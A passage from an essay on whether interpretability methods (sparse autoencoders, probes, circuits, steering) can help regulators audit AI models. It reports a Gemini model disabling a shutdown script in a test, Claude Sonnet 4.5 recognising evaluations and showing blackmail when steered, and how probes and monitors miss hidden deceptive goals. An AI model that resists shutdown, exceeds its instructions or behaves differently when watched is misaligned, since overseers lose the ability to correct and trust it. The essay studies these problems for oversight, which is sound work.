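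The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training prompts properly. Probes that combined about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

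Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. The team trained another linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, and it scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Another explanation Smith and colleagues considered is that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't contain one.

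The autoencoder did have one success. It had a feature for question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this giveaway before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too.

The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority partly because other groups had found that they failed to beat simpler methods at steering models or making them forget dangerous knowledge, and because most of the autoencoders' successes came from rather contrived tasks. The team thought the field had over-invested in them but kept them for exploring unexplained failures. The newsletter edition of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay describes this as DeepMind deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, which overstates the change, since the team planned to move to other interpretability work, including comparing related models and studying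 test models of deception.

The result is more encouraging for regulators than the critics suggest, because the method that performed best also reads activations. However, harmful intent is a property of the prompt, and a person can usually judge it by reading, so a near-perfect score at detecting it is not evidence that a probe could find a goal the model hides.

### Tests by other groups

At about the same time, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes would help a practitioner who has several standard methods and picks whichever does best on a validation set. Under normal conditions, the practitioner would have picked these probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The probes didn't help when training data was scarce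 or unbalanced either, and they often did worse than a standard probe when the prompts changed. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results kept disappearing once the researchers found a stronger method to compare against.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed with DeepMind's interpretation of such tests. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make a better classifier than a probe, so if it does worse, that is weak evidence about whether its features are real. The tests also favour probes because they provide the labelled examples that probes need. DeepMind had thousands of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, but a regulator looking for an unexpected goal has no examples of it to train a probe on.

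In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that autoencoders find are real. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

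The researchers then tested autoencoders on real language models. They held parts of each autoencoder at or near random values, trained the rest, and compared the result with a fully trained version.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well the features can be labelled | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
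| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If a partly random dictionary can get a labelling score of 0.87, a regulator can't treat a high score as proof that the labels describe real features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't be used to confirm that sparse autoencoders have learned something meaningful, not that they learn nothing.

Simple probes can also be unreliable. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes can fail even in straightforward cases and sometimes flag honest answers. Their best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results would have raised it by 0.108. The choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, so two examiners who worded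 their instructions differently could get very different results.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) identifies another weakness that probes and sparse autoencoders share. Both can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, if the training texts combine concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, both methods can fail on a text that combines 1 with 3. The paper proposes keeping sparse features but computing them afresh for each input, which worked in its toy example.

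### What has taken their place

No single method has replaced sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten says researchers have given up on finding one technique that would explain everything, and calls linear probes a workhorse of the field. Natural language autoencoders work without a dictionary. Transcoders learn a dictionary by imitating what a component of the model does to its input, which makes them better suited to tracing circuits, but DeepMind's team doubted that they would transform the field either.

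Sparse autoencoders are still widely used. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and trace some of the conflicting results to the methods researchers chose for comparison. They also warn that a feature can be useful without being part of the model's own computation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would put more money into representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a high-level property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that a model often keeps its overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the broad pattern matters more than any individual part.

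Some newer evidence supports working at this level. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built probes from directions that separate harmful from harmless personas in a model's activations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* reports that, across 10 datasets, these probes performed better on unfamiliar material than probes trained on raw activations. But someone still has to choose the property to look for, so moving to a higher level doesn't solve the problem of unknown dangers.

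### One question instead of a full account

A regulator rarely needs a short description that predicts everything a large model will do, which the argument from complexity shows nobody can write. It may need to know whether a model can break into computer systems, or whether it hides that ability during tests. Both questions have yes-or-no answers, however large the model is. If steering raises the number of hacking tasks a model solves from 10 to 60, the regulator has learned something important without knowing how the model solved any of them.

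The mathematics supports this reply. An explanation in Rao's sense has to imitate the model's outputs, but a verdict on one danger doesn't require that. Rao also proves that an explanation covering a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one covering them all. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott have little ground to object, because representation engineering, which they favour, also picks out one property and leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

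A short answer can still be hard to get. Whether a computer program will ever stop running is a yes-or-no question, yet Alan Turing proved that no method can answer it for every program. A regulator needs evidence that its one-word answer is right, and a model may be too complex for anyone to obtain that evidence.

The point about edge cases therefore still holds. A regulator who asks whether a model ever sabotages code is asking about every prompt, including the rare ones on which a simple account is most likely to fail. If real models resemble the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used, sparse autoencoders will also tend to miss the rarest features. Such failures weaken a finding that something is absent much more than a finding that it is present.

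A weaker form of the doubt about human-graspable mechanisms remains. A regulator might ask whether a model is deceptive and find that no single thing inside it corresponds to deception. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of deception is the threat and matching the probe to it. This narrower question is easier to answer, but the regulator has to know in advance which kind of deception to test for, and may clear a model that deceives in some other way.

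The complaint about results was also reasonable when the critics made it. Potts, who defends the field, admitted in August 2025 that he could not point to a safety success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its circuits or activations helped to explain or fix the problem. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs attacking the model from outside. He would also invest in interpretability, to support those tests and to prepare for when they stopped working.

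## The view that it is useful only as supporting evidence

Some interpretability researchers agree with the critics that current methods won't lead to a reliable scan, but still want examiners to look inside models. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made this case in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), published a few weeks after Amodei's essay. He argued that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is on course to become a highly reliable way to judge the safety of superintelligent systems, but he thinks each is worth having as one layer of defence among several.

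Nanda used to believe that a deceptive model could easily give the right answers but would struggle to fake its internal workings, so examiners have to look inside it. He now thinks this argument applies a double standard, because interpretability has weaknesses as serious as those of outside testing. Interpretability tools miss things, and nobody has a set of known correct answers to check their results against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

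He uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he isn't sure that is the best definition. He expects the powerful systems that come before superintelligence to be much easier to evaluate, so a regulator could accept his argument and still find the methods useful today. He is not very confident in the forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find breakthroughs he can't foresee.

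Nanda thinks testing models from the outside can improve too. An examiner could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded that it isn't being tested, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Interpretability would support such tests. A probe that takes little compute could monitor everything a model does and trigger a slower check when it flags something, or an examiner could use internal evidence to form a hypothesis and then verify it by other means.

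### The pragmatic programme

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that the most ambitious version of the field Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that by December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and had turned to specific safety problems. The team measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that colleagues have planted in a model, and tries the simplest method first, even if that method doesn't involve the model's internals.

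In one investigation, the simplest method was enough to explain behaviour that looked like self-preservation. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction did, the model always complied.

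The team's main example of interpretability helping is Anthropic's examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for evaluation awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nanda (2025) used the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that simple steering can beat more complex methods.

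The 8% is hard to interpret because, as Google DeepMind points out, the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment. In that case, the steering could have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. The team doubts that this happened, but several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. Steering in a random direction wouldn't show whether those concepts caused the behaviour, because a random direction is unlikely to contain them.

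This is less of a problem when a regulator is looking for a capability. Steering a model's activations might make it act badly when it otherwise wouldn't, but is unlikely to give it the skill to complete 50 more hacking tasks. A regulator can therefore rely on steering more as evidence of what a model can do than of what it would do without steering.

### Why an auditor would still want access

Even if interpretability only supports other tests, a regulator may still need access to a model's weights. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The case that auditors need deeper access is much stronger than the case that current interpretability methods make good use of it, because some of the best uses of that access require no interpretability.

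Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, is one of these uses. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but a little fine-tuning can bring them back. An auditor could take the model that completed 10 of 100 hacking tasks, fine-tune it on a few worked solutions, and see whether its score jumped, without having to interpret its activations.

Access also allows stronger attacks. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. The result is often gibberish that a human tester would not think to type. The auditor can also alter the activations directly to search for an internal state that produces the bad behaviour, without first finding a prompt that leads to it. This can help when the behaviour has a hidden trigger, although the auditor may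 find a state that no real prompt would produce.

Outside testers can gain some of this power by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

Their argument for interpretability itself is weaker. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence against tailoring than any number of sample answers. But the auditor can only show that the classifiers they tried failed, and classifiers can miss information that is there, as they did in Donnelly and colleagues' test model.

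In 2024, Casper and colleagues acknowledged that interpretability tools may not yet do what auditors need. They wrote that a detailed mechanistic understanding of the most advanced models was not yet possible, and that researchers often judged interpretability methods by intuition. They called deeper access to models "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply by a practising auditor, rejects even the claim about access. An auditor's job, on this view, is to decide whether something is going wrong, and finding out where or why is a job for the people who fix it. Nor does the auditor have to guess which inputs matter, because the company's records show how the system treated real people.

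That is a good answer for a hiring tool with years of recorded decisions, but an unreleased frontier model has no such records. Cen and Alur go further, writing that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. Evaluation awareness undermines that guarantee, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in use. Even a regulator who only wants to know whether something is wrong may therefore need more than black-box access.

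### A test of usefulness

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that interpretability research is useful when it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. The paper judges this by how precisely the research specifies the action to take and how well it shows that the action works. Anthropic's analysis of Sonnet 4.5's activations during its safety audit does well by this standard, while a paper that merely says its results could inform safety work does badly on both criteria.

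They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often steer models better. Much of the field doesn't yet meet the standard. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

To judge whether a method is useful for policy, Orgad and colleagues ask whether it makes oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment, and whether non-experts can understand the results. A method might pass if it let a regulator restrict one risky use of a model instead of blocking its release.

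They judge that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. They also argue that fully establishing that a model is aligned requires interpretability. If both claims are right, nobody can fully establish alignment today.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum critique, objects that judging interpretability by practical results rewards whatever beats a black-box method on some measure, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This danger is real. In an example from Google DeepMind, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. But regulators have to make decisions about models now, and a well-chosen task at least shows whether a method can help.

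### How much a second method adds

The benefit of layering depends on whether the methods miss the same models. Suppose 100 models hide a dangerous goal. An outside test misses 30 of them, and an internal method misses 40. If the misses are independent, the internal method catches 60% of the 30 that got past the outside test, so only 12 escape both. If the internal method misses all 30 of those, plus 10 others, adding it catches no additional models.

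Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. If the methods miss a share $p$ and $q$ of the dangerous models, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq+\rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $q=0.4$, both methods miss about 19 models if the correlation is 0.3, and about 23 if it is 0.5. A regulator that assumed independence would expect 12.

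Little is known about how closely the errors of interpretability methods correlate with those of other methods. Nanda says that even an inaccurate interpretability method adds value if this correlation is not too high, but he gives no figure. Sonnet 4.5 is an encouraging case, because steering seems to have revealed something the ordinary tests missed, but a regulator can't estimate from one case how often this happens.

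Different methods may also miss the same problems. A behavioural test and a probe often use the same prompts, so if none of them contains a hidden trigger, both methods are likely to miss it. Several internal methods failed on Donnelly and colleagues' test model, and an examiner would also have learned little from reading its reasoning. Fine-tuning and direct attacks on the activations may add more than another probe would, because they don't depend on the examiner already having the right prompt.

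To measure the correlation, researchers would have to run both methods on the same test models and count how many both methods missed. Collections such as AuditBench and Pando could be a starting point, but researchers would need a large number of models. Out of 50 dangerous models, both methods would be expected to miss 6 if their errors were independent and about 9 if the correlation were 0.3. Chance could easily produce that difference.

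The answer might not carry over to real models either. Google DeepMind warns that test models can have quirks that don't generalise. Developers also put far more effort into making a commercial model's answers look good than a test model's, so outside tests could miss more in commercial models.

### When an extra signal misleads

A weak signal can do harm as well as good. An examiner might trust an invented detail in a natural language autoencoder's description, or treat a clean probe result as a reason to stop testing. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance on the tasks they are meant to support. Casper and colleagues warn that poor black-box audits can create false confidence in a system. A poor white-box audit could do the same, perhaps more persuasively.

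False alarms matter too. Suppose the 100 dangerous models are part of a group of 1,000. The outside test wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound models, and the weaker internal method wrongly flags 20%. If all the errors are independent, the result depends on how the regulator combines the two methods:

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged (of 100) | Sound models flagged (of 900) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use the outside test alone | 70 | 45 |
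| Flag if either method does | 88 | 216 |
| Flag only if both do | 42 | 9 |

Acting when either alarm goes off catches 18 more dangerous models but wrongly flags 171 more sound ones. Requiring both nearly eliminates false alarms but lets 58 dangerous models through. Nanda's arrangement, in which a probe that takes little compute decides when to run a slower check, also lets dangerous models through unless the examiner sets the probe to fire very easily.

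The internal method is still useful, but this limits what a regulator should do when it flags a model. If a model passes the outside test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to 3.4%. If the internal method then flags it, the chance rises to 9.5%, almost the original 10%. That would justify more testing, such as fine-tuning the model or trying new prompts based on what the internal method found, but it would be a poor reason to block a release.

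## Whether two examiners would reach the same conclusion

A regulator can't rely on a method whose result depends on who applies it. If two competent examiners can study the same model with the same tool and reach opposite conclusions, a developer who dislikes one result can commission a second examination in the hope of a more favorable one.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, and a company might use a circuit for this. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether a second analyst, making different but equally defensible choices, would file a compatible account.

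### A test on circuits

The experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a task that researchers know well. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". Software finds the circuit behind this answer by estimating how much each of the model's 32,491 internal connections contributes to it and keeping those that contribute most.

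The analyst has to make several choices. When they remove a connection, they must replace it with something, such as zero or the signal from an altered prompt, and decide how to alter that prompt. They also choose how to score the connections, how to measure the effect on the answer, where to set the cut-off, how to word the prompts and which sample of prompts to use. Mahale took every option from published software and combined these options into 18,480 specifications, each representing one analyst's settings. Mahale fixed and timestamped the analysis plan before the main run to avoid picking convenient results afterwards.

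A simple program then turned each circuit into a statement for the filing. It recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few, a moderate number of, or many components.

One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit passed the cut-off in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a statement.

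### The flip rate and the filing criterion

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random produce different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications produce statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten analysts examine a model. Six file the same statement, three file a second and one files a third. There are $10\times 9=90$ ways to pick one analyst and then another, and the two agree in $6\times 5+3\times 2=36$ of them. The flip rate is therefore $1-36/90=0.6$.

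The filing criterion depends on the share of specifications that produce the commonest statement, written $\pi^*$. A claim is fit to file if

$$\pi^*\geq 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of dissent that the authority will tolerate. For the ten analysts, $\pi^*$ is 0.6. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and even at 20%, eight of the ten would have to agree.

The GPT-2 statements were less consistent. Two specifications disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, with a share of only 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers. The next most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. These statements contradict each other, although they describe the same model doing the same task. The median pair of circuits behind the statements shared only 4% of their connections.

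The flip rate depends partly on how many different statements are possible. Nine occurred here, so the rate could not have gone much above 89%. But Mahale also tried a much simpler statement for people affected by an AI system's decision. It had only two versions and still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

Mahale then checked how much disagreement remained after removing some of the analysts' freedom.

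| Restriction | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---:|
| None | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same replacement for removed connections | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuit size left out and held fixed | 27.1% |

Agreeing on the evaluation metric, which measures the effect on the answer, reduced disagreement more than agreeing on any other single choice, but most of the disagreement remained. A regulator could easily standardise the wrong choice. Two choices, how to replace removed connections and how to alter the prompt, together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, but fixing either one barely changed how often the statements disagreed.

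The 27.1% in the last row averages very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all produced the same statement, probably because circuits that large include most of the model. Among smaller circuits of equal size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed.

### How much weight the result can bear

Circuits that look different might still do the same job, in which case the disagreement would matter less. Mahale tested this by comparing which prompts each circuit got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

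The 73% figure may overstate how much real filings would differ, because a competent analyst would probably not file the smallest circuits. Those circuits chose the right one of two names only 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and a third of all the statements came from circuits with just ten connections. The figure also depends on the mix of metrics, since one of the four supplied 52% of the statements. Even among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections, though, more than half of the pairs disagreed.

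The circuits the software found disagreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random sets of connections of the same size. The circuits therefore reflected something about the model, though too little to make the statements dependable.

The study has one author and covers one small, old model and one task. It tests only circuits, so it doesn't show how stable a probe or a steering experiment would be. Each "analyst" in the study is a combination of settings, and all combinations count equally, whereas real analysts might mostly use the same few defaults. Mahale had planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it by August 2026, and says the effect of moving to larger models is not obvious.

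### When several explanations fit

Better technique would remove some of this disagreement, but even flawless circuits can conflict. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

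The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps. This gave about 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for each inside the network. To test a match, they replaced some of the network's internal values with the values it produced for another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways of fitting them to the network's neurons.

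The number of circuit explanations grew with the size of the network. The median was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as 0 or 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

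All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in larger networks. They argue, reasonably, that anyone who expects it to disappear has to show why.

Redundancy in a network can lead two examiners to different conclusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of the field, gives the example of a network that copies its input into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. One examiner switches off B, sees that the output is still correct, and concludes that A produces it. Another switches off A and credits B. Each has found a sufficient component but missed the rest of the mechanism.

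Further experiments can resolve some disagreements between examiners. In this case, forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which an account based on B alone can't explain. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the account based on A alone. In a large model, though, the backup route may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiment will reveal it.

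Redundancy can also falsely reassure examiners. Switching off a component sometimes changes nothing because other parts of the model compensate. An examiner who switched off a component involved in deception might therefore wrongly conclude that it played no part.

### Dictionaries that depend on a random start

Sparse autoencoders are another source of disagreement. A setting called the seed determines the random numbers from which their training starts. If autoencoders recovered the model's own list of features, the seed wouldn't matter much.

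Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had about 32,000 features and saw the same text in the same order, and only the random seed differed. The researchers paired the features of the two autoencoders as closely as they could and counted a pair as shared if the directions nearly matched. Only 42% of features were shared, and the figure was 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times the size.

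Training more autoencoders increased the overlap only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One seemed to respond to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the other autoencoder in that comparison had no similar feature. An examiner can't tell from a clear label whether a colleague's autoencoder would contain the same feature.

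Korznikov and colleagues noticed that an autoencoder's error stops falling early in training, while its feature directions are still close to their random starting points. If training only adjusts those directions slightly, that may help explain why different seeds lead to different dictionaries. The autoencoder's design also matters. On artificial data in which every feature was equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 true features, and another recovered three.

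The most reassuring evidence comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared with a different seed. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most turned up either in nearly every run or in almost none.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

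Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they weren't pure noise. But each autoencoder divided that region differently, so the individual features didn't match. This suggests that examiners should compare the regions their dictionaries cover as well as individual features.

A regulator could therefore put more trust in a feature that reappears across many seeds, but discarding unstable features could remove the one the regulator needs. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so a feature tied to a rare trigger might also be hard to reproduce. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test this with dangerous behaviours.

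### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Examiners can also agree and be wrong. One way to check a method is to apply it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any learned concepts the method finds in it are false positives.

Brain scanning, which Amodei uses as his model for interpretability, once had this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for matches that would occur by chance.

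In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random ones, and trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model then labelled a sample of the features, and the researchers scored each label by how well it predicted where the feature would be active.

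In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. But the scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers gave the model fresh random numbers in place of each word. These results suggest that the autoencoders were largely picking up patterns in the text, which random layers preserve. A second examiner would get the same high score, so repeating the analysis wouldn't expose the problem.

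Another measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, regardless of layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The label scores also distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small.

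Probes can fail in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test in which probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, none of the real model's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the copies.

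This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and a probe can learn that "wonderful" usually means a good review. Training did make a difference on other tasks. In BERT's middle layers, probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies. In Pythia-160M, probes for the locations of places did so by the final layers, though the place names already contained much of that information.

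A serious concern is that the probe meant to detect whether a model thinks it is being tested may only detect differences in wording. Texts from tests and ordinary use often differ in this way, so the probe might separate them even in a model that has no concept of a test. If the probe did no better on the real model than on copies with random weights, an examiner would have no evidence that the model recognises tests.

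### Whether probes and interventions fare better

Two examiners who build a simple probe by subtracting one average activation from another will get the same direction if they use the same model, layer and texts, because the method involves no random start. They can disagree if they choose their own texts. In Natarajan and colleagues' study, the wording of the training instructions accounted for most of the variation in how well deception probes performed.

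Findings from causal interventions can also be unstable, even though these interventions look sturdier because they change what the model does. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the effect of a single component varies widely from one input to the next. Circuit-finding methods amplify this variation, so small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits.

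A causal test can also be too easy to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which a researcher proposes an algorithm, translates between its steps and the network's activations, and checks that changing one has the predicted effect on the other. They proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task.

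They also found such matches in practice. On the same kind of task Mahale used, a complicated translation passed the test perfectly on Pythia models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. When they allowed only linear translations, which can rotate the activations but not reshape them, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

Restricting examiners to linear translations would therefore prevent many false matches, but they might miss anything that a model represents non-linearly. That risk may be modest. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation of a variable with a causal role in a pretrained language model, although small networks trained on artificial tasks provide examples. However, researchers who mostly use linear tools are less likely to find such representations.

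Interventions are more dependable when the conclusion rests on the model's behaviour. Suppose one examiner steers a model along one direction and its score on the hacking tasks rises from 10 to 60, while another steers it along a different direction and gets 45. Both have shown that the model can do far more than its original score indicated. If a third examiner chooses a poor direction and the score stays at 10, the other two results are still valid.

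Two examiners are more likely to disagree about a model's motives. An examiner of Claude Sonnet 4.5 who happened to steer with one of the directions that didn't lead to blackmail could have reached a more reassuring conclusion than Anthropic did.

### What a standard protocol could fix

A regulator could get perfect agreement by prescribing every detail, but nobody would learn whether other reasonable settings gave the opposite answer. If all examiners had to use the same one of Mahale's 15,840 specifications, they would all file the same statement, or all find no circuit, because of the rule.

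Mahale proposes keeping the variation and measuring it. Whoever files a claim would list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each. They would also publish the rule for turning results into statements, run the analysis with all the listed settings, and report what share of the results supports the claim. The regulator would not have to decide which settings were correct.

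This approach is sensible, but the company filing the claim could manipulate it by leaving out settings that gave inconvenient results, or by wording its statement so vaguely that every analysis supported it. It would be better for the regulator to choose the range of settings and the form of the statement before anyone has seen the results.

Checks against random networks should also be part of any protocol, because they are cheap. An examiner runs the same analysis on the real model and on $B$ randomised versions of it. If $k$ of those score at least as well as the real model, the chance of a result this good from a network with no relevant learning is estimated as

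$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 randomised versions matches the real model, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, $p$ rises to about 0.095, which most scientists would not accept as evidence. The examiner doesn't have to train a new language model to make these versions, and can often just scramble the activations at one layer or shuffle the labels on the texts.

A protocol could require training sparse autoencoders from several random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from multiple runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them to build a new autoencoder. The new autoencoder was more stable than an ordinary one and, after a little more training, reconstructed activations about as well.

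None of these measures can help examiners choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of surviving explanations instead of picking one. A regulator can often work with such a set. The tens of thousands of explanations for the XOR network differ on how it works, but all of them have it computing XOR. Similarly, examiners who disagree about why steering raised a model's hacking score can still agree that the model can hack.

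The regulator is in a weaker position when its decision depends on the mechanism. For example, a developer might claim that retraining has removed a deceptive goal, while an outside examiner suspects the goal remains and now works through another route. If the evidence fits both accounts, following the same protocol won't settle the dispute. The examiners will need an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results.

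## Whether looking inside reveals more than outside testing

Different examiners may be able to reproduce a finding from a model's activations, but interpretability adds nothing if they could have reached the same finding just by chatting to the model. To measure what it adds, researchers compare how often examiners discover a test model's hidden behaviour with and without access to its internals.

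### An audit of 56 models

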